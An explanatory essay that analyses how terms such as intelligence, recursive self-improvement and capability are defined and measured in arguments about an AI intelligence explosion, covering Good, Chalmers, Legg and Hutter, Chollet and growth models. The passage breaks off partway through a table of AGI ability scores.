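# What "intelligence", "self-modification" and "capability" mean in arguments about AI takeoff

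## The takeoff argument and the words it depends on

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI of far greater ability. Most arguments that the transition would be quick rest on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then give more help with the next ones. Writers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and the accelerating growth it might produce an intelligence explosion. They disagree about whether what grows is intelligence, the range of tasks a system can do, the efficiency of its software, or the amount of research that gets done. An argument that works for one of these can fail for another.

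### Good's argument

The classic version comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, fitted it into three sentences. (Many later writers date the paper 1965.) Spelled out, the steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
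2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

The definition in step 1 is stronger than it has to be, because the argument depends on only one of the "intellectual activities", designing machines. A machine that did this better than everyone would start the loop even if it wrote dull poetry. The loop would not start if the machine were ahead of us in everything except machine design.

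"Design" is also only part of making a machine. A modern AI system has to be trained for a long time on many chips, and a cleverer designer does not automatically shorten that training run. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers published a white paper warning of an intelligence explosion. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they named slow training runs and limits on computing power among the things that could prevent many of their scenarios.

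The phrase "better machines" doesn't specify what the machines are better than. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the comparison in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same goes for its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

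If each machine is better than the last, intelligence keeps rising, but it need not explode. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on rises at every step but never reaches 2. To conclude that machines will leave human intelligence far behind, one needs a further premise about how large the steps are. To conclude that this will happen soon, one also needs a premise about how long each step takes.

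A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had explained "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". That essay describes an explosion of science, in which people teach a machine how it is built and ask it to design a "far more economical and larger machine", after which medicine and other fields advance by giant strides every month. The later paper describes an explosion of intelligence instead. Good also allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it.

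In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took issue with Good's word "unquestionably". He considered it an open question what return an AI gets from using its thinking to improve its thinking. If each gain requires exponentially more computing power than the one before, the process fizzles. If the returns resemble those of the world economy, growth stays roughly exponential, perhaps at a higher rate than today's. Good's explosion follows only if the AI can quickly turn its gains into more hardware, faster processing and better algorithms.

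Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same multiplier and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The size of the return and the time it takes to arrive are separate quantities, and Good's five steps specify neither.

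### Faster, cheaper, or able to do new things

Suppose that a machine designs one new AI system a year on computers costing $10 million, and that its successor is "twice as good".

A machine might design a successor that is "twice as good" as itself. If that means twice as fast, the successor finishes its thinking for the next design in six months instead of a year, but any step that faster thinking can't speed up takes as long as before. If it means half the price, the same $10 million now runs two machines, and the gain depends on how well two designers can divide the work. In both cases, the old system could have reached the same designs with more time or money. If "better" instead means able to solve kinds of problems that the old machine could not solve in any amount of time, the next design may be quite new. But then it is unclear what "twice" means, and we can't tell from the description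 how soon the next gain will come.

Chalmers separates these cases by stipulating that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. He therefore treats the "speed explosion" as an argument logically independent of Good's. It goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Chalmers quotes a compact version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and has since disowned. In that version, computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once AI systems do the designing, the first doubling takes two calendar years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit within four years, even though no designer ever has an idea that a human-level designer could not have had.

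One reply is that the differences stop mattering in the long run. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, distinguishes a collective superintelligence, which people can improve by adding more minds or organising them better, from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Each kind is suited to different tasks, but each could eventually produce the other, so in the long run they can do the same things. That may well be right about where the process ends, but it leaves the speed largely open, since a large population of ordinary minds might need a week or a century to invent an extraordinary one.

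### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad sets out what these arguments have to specify. Following a 2012 volume by Eden and colleagues, Thorstad divides any "singularity hypothesis" into three parts: a quantity, a claim that growth in this quantity will accelerate, and a claim that the accelerated growth will bring about a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad thinks that the growth assumptions behind these arguments lack support.

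In the version Thorstad attacks, the quantity that accelerates is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and the break comes when humanity's fate depends on agents far more intelligent than any human. In the speed explosion the quantity is processing speed, and in Good's 1962 essay it is closer to the rate of scientific discovery. Every version needs a separate argument for the break, because a score can accelerate for years while little changes outside the laboratory.

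Advocates have specified how large the break would be. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad cites, set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level of general intelligence. Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The first standard requires a measure of intelligence that can compare ratios, while the second requires one that can compare distances.

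### Operational definitions and types of scale

An operational definition fixes the meaning of a term by a procedure for measuring it. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, whose laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that Bridgman concluded that even length is several concepts, since we measure a room with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light. Two procedures may share a name if they give the same results wherever both apply, but that agreement has to be checked. Bridgman also warned that because numbers go on forever, people are tempted to assume that whatever they use numbers to measure does too.

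Anyone who claims that machine intelligence will grow a thousandfold should be able to say what result on what measure would show that growth, and whether the measure still works so far above the human range. This requires only a modest form of operationalism. Philosophers now regard the stronger form, in which a concept is nothing more than its measuring procedure, as extreme.

The kind of instrument matters as well. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how far one may change the numbers without losing anything real:

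| Scale | Example | Permitted change of numbers | What has meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any that keeps the order | More or less |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiply by a positive constant and add another | Also the comparison of differences |
| Ratio | Length | Multiply by a positive constant | Also "twice as much" |

Whether one day is "twice as hot" as another depends on the temperature scale. Days at 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are at 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second number is double the first only in Celsius. Equal differences stay equal on both scales, since the steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit.

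Stevens thought that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and that they have no need to define zero intelligence. If so, Chalmers's comparison with the mouse, which needs an interval scale, is questionable, and "100 to 1,000 times as intelligent" has no settled meaning without a ratio scale. Statisticians have disputed how strictly to apply these categories (Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* is one critique), and Stevens conceded that researchers often get useful results from averages that his rules forbid. But averaging test scores departs less from those rules than extrapolating them over several orders of magnitude does.

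Thorstad grants the notion of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but questions claims that it has increased by very large amounts. One such claim is that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. He asks what sense of "intelligence" could make this true and still support the takeoff argument.

### Linear, exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

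"Accelerating" is ambiguous too. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth from relative growth. Going from 1 to 2 is equivalent to going from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, and to going from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Exponential growth therefore accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms, because its percentage rate stays constant. The distinction corresponds to Stevens's scales, since comparing absolute growth requires meaningful differences and calculating percentages requires meaningful ratios.

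A single equation covers most of the cases in the literature. The philosopher Toby Ord sets it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is some measure of an AI system's ability, dA/dt is the rate at which A changes, k is a positive constant, and p is the growth exponent, which sets how strongly the rate depends on A. (Ord calls this exponent r, but other papers use r for a different number.) When p is 0, the rate does not depend on A, and growth is linear. When p is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate.

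Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, k × A^(p−1). It falls as A rises if p is below 1, holds steady if p equals 1, and climbs if p is above 1. With k equal to 1 a year and A starting at 1, the values are:

| Years elapsed | p = 0 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 | p = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 55 | infinite |

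In the last column, A passes every finite level before the end of year four, which is called singular growth. For p = 1.25 the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/4)^4, where t is the time in years, and the term in brackets reaches zero at t = 4. For p = 0.75 the solution is A = (1 + t/4)^4, which reaches 16 at t = 4 and keeps rising, but at a falling percentage rate. After one year the three curves with feedback have reached 2.4, 2.7 and 3.2, so telling them apart at that point would require precise measurement.

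The speed explosion belongs in the singular class. Each doubling of speed halves the time to the next doubling, so the relative growth rate is proportional to speed, which corresponds to p = 2.

With this equation, every p above 1 gives a singularity, but Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending in one. Super-exponential growth means that the percentage rate keeps rising without limit, so that A eventually overtakes every exponential. Replacing the right-hand side with A × log A, using the natural logarithm, gives growth of this kind. Starting from 2, A reaches about 27 million billion after four years, yet it is finite then and at every later date. A singularity occurs exactly when the times for successive gains in A shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, because A then reaches infinity on a definite date.

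People can use a hyperbolic growth model without believing that ability will become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it will. The claim is that the curve might fit well over a large range of ability before something else takes over. How large that range is remains a separate question, and population forecasts give reason for caution. Thorstad recalls a well-known 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth led to an infinite world population by 2026. Thorstad also notes that by 2019 the United Nations was projecting that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

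### "Recursive self-improvement" in 2026

These distinctions now matter for public claims, because "recursive self-improvement" came into common use in 2026 without an agreed meaning. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applied it to models that go on learning after their training ends. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) discussed laboratories automating large parts of their research and engineering. By June, when the AI company Anthropic warned that AI might soon develop without human involvement, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) explained the phrase as AI systems building, testing and improving themselves. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that in September OpenAI's account of its own research used the abbreviation RSI without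 expanding it, and he called it "their new AGI". Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, were more careful with the related term "intelligence explosion". They gave the 25 researchers they interviewed a definition that included exponential growth and a point past which the process needs no humans, and found more scepticism about explosive growth among academics than among researchers at the leading companies. Ord counts even cases in which humans still do almost all the work as recursive self-improvement, and he points to minor examples that have already happened. Anthropic, as Der Spiegel (2026) reports, holds that nobody has achieved it yet, but he and the company could agree on all the facts and differ only over what the term means.

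## Intelligence as success at reaching goals

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, which leaves open which activities count and how much weight each gets. Under other definitions, an agent's intelligence depends only on how well it achieves its goals. These definitions suit the takeoff debate because they apply even to machines that work nothing like a brain, and because some of them give a number that one could in principle plot over time. Whether that number can grow explosively depends on how one calculates it.

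### Universal intelligence

The most detailed version comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condenses them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It then turns that sentence into a formula.

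In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Like food in dog training, the reward shows the agent how well it is doing without requiring it to understand language. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent if it has correctly guessed the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

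The formula adds up the agent's success in every such environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, whatever has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
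- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. An irregular string of the same length has high complexity.
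- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The limit on total reward determines how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then finds a way to earn 1 every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a time scale for comparing them, so in their definition the limited reward can be spread over early or late rounds, depending on the environment.

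The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment μ. This applies Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, even though a polynomial that fits the four numbers equally well continues with 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that expect simple patterns.

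Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that every agent gets a score between zero and one. No V exceeds 1, so Υ can't exceed the sum of the weights, which is itself at most 1. This is because no program the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another. If the machine is fed coin flips, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), and no series of flips can begin with two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. The weights do too, since each environment contributes only its shortest program.

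A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, assigns higher initial probability to simpler ones, updates on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

### What the weights do

For example, a simple environment with a 2-bit description has a weight of 1/4, and a more complicated one with a 5-bit description has a weight of 1/32.

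| Agent | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complicated environment | Contribution to Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.225 + 0.00625 = 0.23125 |
| Expert | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.03125 = 0.23125 |

The expert has mastered the complicated environment, where the novice mostly fails, but scoring a tenth lower in the simple one cancels that advantage. Even the complicated environment has a description of only 5 bits. An environment with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million, so mastering it perfectly would add less than 0.000001 to the score. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. On their measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

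An environment can be complex without being difficult, since one with a very long description can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Complicated environments also far outnumber simple ones, so an agent that improved across a broad class of them would raise its Υ by more than the table suggests. But a program that became the best AI designer in the world and improved at nothing else would start Good's feedback loop even though its Υ would barely rise.

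The weights also depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be longer on another. If a different machine needed 5 bits for the simple environment and 2 for the complicated one, the tied scores would become 0.275 for the expert and about 0.078 for the novice. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to choose the right one. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AIXI is certain to have the maximum score only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

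Since K is not computable, nobody can calculate a real system's exact score. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating it from a large sample of simulated environments. They did not know how well a human would score, and thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

### Growth under a ceiling

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, cannot exceed 1, so nothing can reach Loosemore and Goertzel's minimum of 100 times the human level unless humans score 0.01 or less. The bound also rules out singular growth in Υ and limits how long exponential growth can last. Hutter concluded in 2012: "At face value, this would make an intelligence explosion impossible."

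He illustrated the point with a world that consists only of games of tic-tac-toe. Programs easily learn the optimal strategy, and nothing can play better, however fast its computer. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but no feasible computer could do this, so players can keep getting closer to optimal play without reaching it. The real world is vastly richer than chess, but it might also have a best possible way to behave, in which case the same holds as in chess.

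Hutter doubted, however, that humans are already close to the maximum score, although he could not rule it out. He also suggested that among agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in score might decide which of them survives or transforms the universe, much as split seconds decide a race, though he called the analogy weak. One can also stretch the scale until the maximum lies at infinity, but Hutter did not think that this would produce a real explosion.

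If the complicated environment in the two-environment example is the discovery of new medicines, an agent whose score there rises from 0.2 to 1.0 has transformed medicine but gained only 0.025 on Υ. A takeoff could therefore have enormous effects and barely change Υ. The ceiling on Υ refutes the claim that universal intelligence will grow without bound, but not the claim that machines will soon do things far beyond us, because Υ is too coarse to settle that claim either way.

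### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measures an agent's success by how unlikely a random pick would be to do as well. To find that probability, he counts the possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. Optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the probability's reciprocal. A machine that finds a chip layout in the best 1,024th of all layouts has achieved 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power 10. Finding a layout in the best 1,048,576th would be 20 bits.

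The second layout is twice as good in bits, although the machine has hit a target 1,024 times smaller. Suppose the machine tries layouts at random and keeps the best. On average it needs 1,024 tries to find a 10-bit layout and more than a million to find a 20-bit one. Each doubling of the number of tries adds roughly one bit. If the machine's computing power doubles every year, its optimization power grows by about one bit a year, so exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in bits. A machine that searches cleverly can do better, but anyone who predicts an explosion in bits has to explain where the cleverness comes from and why it keeps growing.

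This score has a ceiling too, which varies with the problem. With only 1,024 possible layouts, no machine can score more than 10 bits. One reader objected that the score seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space and leaves out how many trials the process needed. The score also depends on what the agent wants. An agent that is indifferent among the better half of all outcomes can never score more than 1 bit, whatever its abilities. Conversely, any series of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we imagine a mind that wanted exactly that series. To address this, Yudkowsky credits a mind with preferences only if doing so helps predict what happens next.

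Another reader asked how optimization power differs from wealth and political power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits achieved in some arbitrary domain. The chess computer doesn't meet this definition because it works in only one domain, and neither, presumably, does the billionaire who pays for a thousand attempts, because that method is inefficient.

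### Dividing by the resources used

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) proposed defining intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. "Optimization power" is their name for the concept in Legg and Hutter's informal definition. Under this proposal, if two agents achieve the same result, the one that needs less time or computing is more intelligent.

A machine that finds a 20-bit chip layout in 10 hours on one chip works at a rate of 2 bits an hour. If better software lets it find the same layout in 5 hours, the rate rises to 4 bits an hour and its intelligence doubles, even though its output is unchanged. Its intelligence would also double if it used the full 10 hours to find a 40-bit layout, which is about one in a trillion. The definition treats these gains as equal, but someone who cares about new abilities would treat them very differently.

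This quantity has no built-in ceiling, because the divisor, resource use, can keep shrinking. Under this definition, falling resource use alone can produce an intelligence explosion, even if no machine ever solves a problem it could not solve before. Ord prefers to call this kind of growth an efficiency explosion.

The division also gives some odd results. The random searcher achieves about a hundredth of a bit per try if it stops at 1,024 tries, but only about a fifty-thousandth if it continues to 1,048,576. By this measure, running longer makes it about 500 times less intelligent, even though it finds a much better layout. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted Yudkowsky's essay as *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader named Richard Kennaway noted that bits per second has a related problem, because the rate rises in proportion to clock speed, but speeding up a desk calculator a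 billionfold would not make it intelligent.

Legg and Hutter had already considered putting resource limits into the definition, and rejected them as either superfluous or wrong. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They regarded intelligence per unit of computing as an important goal for AI research, but distinct from intelligence. Keeping the two separate seems clearer, at least in arguments about takeoff, because otherwise a system could count as more intelligent when it only needs less computing to do the same things.

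### Chollet's definition and his argument against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but he measures it mostly relative to experience. By his 2019 definition, which underlies his ARC-AGI tests, a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its priors (what its makers built in) and its experience (how much it has practised). Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge play an unfamiliar game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition. If a program's makers wrote the strategy into it, playing well does not count towards its intelligence.

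On Chollet's definition, a system can become more skilled without becoming any more intelligent. A system whose learning efficiency never improves can still keep acquiring skills if it gets enough practice, and a thousand copies practising in parallel would get plenty. Learning efficiency also has a limit, because any learner needs enough examples to distinguish the correct rule from the alternatives. If that takes at least ten examples, a learner that now needs 10,000 can become at most 1,000 times as efficient at learning that rule. So machines' capabilities could take off without much growth in their intelligence.

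Chollet had argued against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". According to his own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. Our environment currently limits our intelligence more than our brains do, and much of that intelligence is stored outside us, in civilisation. If this is right, a machine that redesigns its own "brain" improves a part that wasn't limiting the system, and its intelligence could not explode unless everything around it improved too. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep rising with civilisation and AI, but only linearly, as in other sciences.

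He supported this by claiming that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human, and he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this use of a theorem he considered trivial.

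In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky points out that the no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those of a universe in which a thousand heads in a row are no reason to expect another. Our universe has patterns, and he ranks several ways of predicting coin flips by how many patterns they can exploit. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of heads at (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2), learns the bias of any coin. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. A person can also recognise that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, which Laplace's rule cannot. An ideal reasoner much like AIXI would find every pattern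 that a short program can generate. In any world like ours, each of these predictors is more general than the one before, though none is general in the theorem's sense.

This answers the theorem, which weakens Chollet's position. His argument about the environment is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky replies that nobody claims a mind can solve problems without an environment, and that human brains work well in many environments evolution never prepared them for, including the Moon. He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from scratch, without the culture a human expert needs. By playing against itself for three days, it surpassed all the knowledge human players had accumulated.

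But AlphaGo Zero could practise at computer speed because the whole environment of Go fits inside a computer. The example shows that stored human knowledge isn't always a bottleneck, but not that a machine can speed up a clinical trial. Another of Yudkowsky's examples even supports Chollet. He remarks that people in 1517 would not have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. They had much the same brains as we do, so the difference between us and them is mostly the civilisation around us. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) calls what grew in the meantime "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of technology, as distinct from an individual's cognitive capacity.

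Chollet's argument still applies to isolated minds, but it applies less to AI systems that use laboratories and the internet and work alongside many copies of themselves. Yudkowsky doesn't see why it should matter whether one agent or a hundred does the improving. Chollet's own premise, that intelligence belongs to a larger system, also leaves open whether that system could undergo an intelligence explosion.

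### Speed from inside and outside

Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, does not capture what a machine gains from being faster. In their framework the environment waits for the agent to move, so a machine that makes the same choices in a tenth of the time has the same Υ. Their definition therefore implies that speed alone is not intelligence, which Chalmers had to stipulate.

In his 2012 paper, Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world while humans watch from outside. If extra computing power speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change within their world, because their thoughts and clocks speed up together. They only see the outside world slow down. If their speed grew hyperbolically, they would live through an endless future in a finite amount of our time and see our world come to a halt, without ever becoming more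 intelligent.

People outside would see the society speed up. For a while they could record it and play it back in slow motion, with a growing lag, until their recording equipment could no longer keep up. The society might also look more and more like noise to them, since a society with good reasons to compress its information would produce signals that outsiders can't tell from random ones. Hutter concludes that neither the outsiders nor the society's members would witness an intelligence explosion.

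Hutter's results change when the speed-up is uneven. An agent that runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions are better reasoned, but it gets less information per unit of its own time. When the surroundings run faster, the agent gets more information and has less time to think. Both kinds of gain probably have limits, because there is only so much one can infer from a few facts or absorb in a moment. Using the computing power to add more inhabitants doesn't make any of them more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people who make a decision and its quality.

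More computation makes a program more intelligent only if the program puts it to use. Many search and planning programs produce better answers the longer they run, and in simple settings some reach the best possible answer. In realistic learning problems they tend to level off before that. If two programs always give the same answers, Hutter is unsure whether to call the faster one more intelligent. But speed improves the answers when there is a deadline. A chess program that has to move within two minutes, for example, can search deeper and find better moves if it runs faster. Hutter found no clear boundary between speed and quality. He also thought an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated society with fixed computing power, even if its algorithms improved, though some recent growth models allow for that possibility.

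### Superintelligence as more than a large organisation

Universal intelligence is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places AI systems on a continuum that ends with AIXI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far above that level, and AIXI is the limit that ASI can approach but never reach.

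The report uses the measure only as a guide and doesn't assign scores to the stages. It concedes that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems that have to be useful in ours. One could restrict the tasks to those of present or future human interest, but would lose some of the mathematical guarantees. The report also cautions that AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with the procedure that trains a language model. A comparison with a finished model requires giving AIXI the same training data first.

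Genewein and colleagues also give a more concrete standard, which compares an ASI with a large organisation. The ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and work perhaps ten times faster or more. With 20,000 experts, this means matching or beating 200,000 years of expert work in a year. The experts are limited to the technology and culture of 2010. Otherwise they could build an ASI to solve the problem, and the standard would rise with every improvement in AI. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans could no longer improve its performance, but they decided against this, partly because it might be a much higher standard.

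Nobody can assemble 20,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010, so the standard is a thought experiment. It does avoid the problem with "100 times as intelligent", because it compares results on the same problem and needs no scale of intelligence. But it no longer describes the same thing as Υ. The report discusses the possibility that capabilities will grow hyperbolically if AI systems speed up AI research, and Υ can't grow hyperbolically because it can't exceed 1. The report also notes that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for only linear gains in intelligence.

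Under this standard, a single ASI could also consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues say that running more copies of a system does not make any one of them more intelligent, but that the copies together might be far more capable than one. A data centre full of systems, each no better than a good human expert, could then qualify as superintelligent if the systems could work together as well as the 20,000 people are supposed to. Genewein and colleagues consider the behaviour of such collectives poorly understood.

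## Intelligence as a set of mental abilities

In everyday use, "intelligence" means mental abilities such as reasoning, memory and facility with words, which psychologists have tested for more than a century. A person can have plenty of these abilities and achieve very little. A takeoff argument that uses this meaning therefore has to show both that an AI's abilities will grow and that this growth will let it achieve more.

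### The general factor among humans

People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on arithmetic and on puzzles about rotated shapes. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor, g, accounts for these correlations. Psychologists estimate g using factor analysis, which summarises many correlated scores in a few numbers. A person's g is roughly a weighted average of their test scores, with the most weight on the tests that correlate most strongly with the others.

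Psychologists have long disputed whether g is more than a summary. *Human intelligence as a psychologist sees it* (Radev, 2017) describes Louis Thurstone's 1938 theory, which has seven separate abilities, such as memory, reasoning and word fluency, and doesn't reduce them to one. Raymond Cattell and John Horn later combined the two views, with g at the top and two broad factors below it: fluid intelligence, for solving new problems, and crystallised intelligence, for using what one has learned. Godfrey Thomson had already shown in 1916 that the correlations between test scores could arise without any general ability. If each test draws on a large random selection of small, unrelated mental processes, any two tests will share some of them, and people's scores on the two will correlate.

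g describes how people differ. People have similar brains, and most of them went to school. Machines vary far more. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than anyone but can't hold a conversation. A factor analysis of AI models' scores may well yield a general factor too, since developers who spend more on training tend to get models that are better at most things. But that factor might reflect budgets and training methods, and it may not match the human one. Factor analysis also misses whatever people have in common. If everyone recognised faces equally well, face recognition would contribute nothing to g, but a machine might lack it altogether. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to psychologists' work on it.

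An IQ score compares a person's test result with other people's and doesn't count units of intelligence. Test makers try the test on a large sample of people, then set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) at 15. An IQ of 130 means that about 1 person in 44 scores that high, not that the person has 30% more intelligence than average. An IQ of 200 would correspond to about 1 person in 76 billion, and only about 8 billion people are alive. If everyone became twice as good at every test, the average IQ would still be 100 once test makers drew a new sample.

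A machine that outscores everybody on every test ranks first in IQ. A successor that outscores it takes first place, but IQ doesn't measure how much more intelligent the successor is. A ranking is enough to describe Chalmers's sequence of ever more intelligent machines, but not to support a claim about the size of each increase.

### Scoring AI systems on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply these categories to AI. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which developed from Cattell and Horn's theory and draws on over a century of factor analyses. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

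| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
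| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what one has just learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
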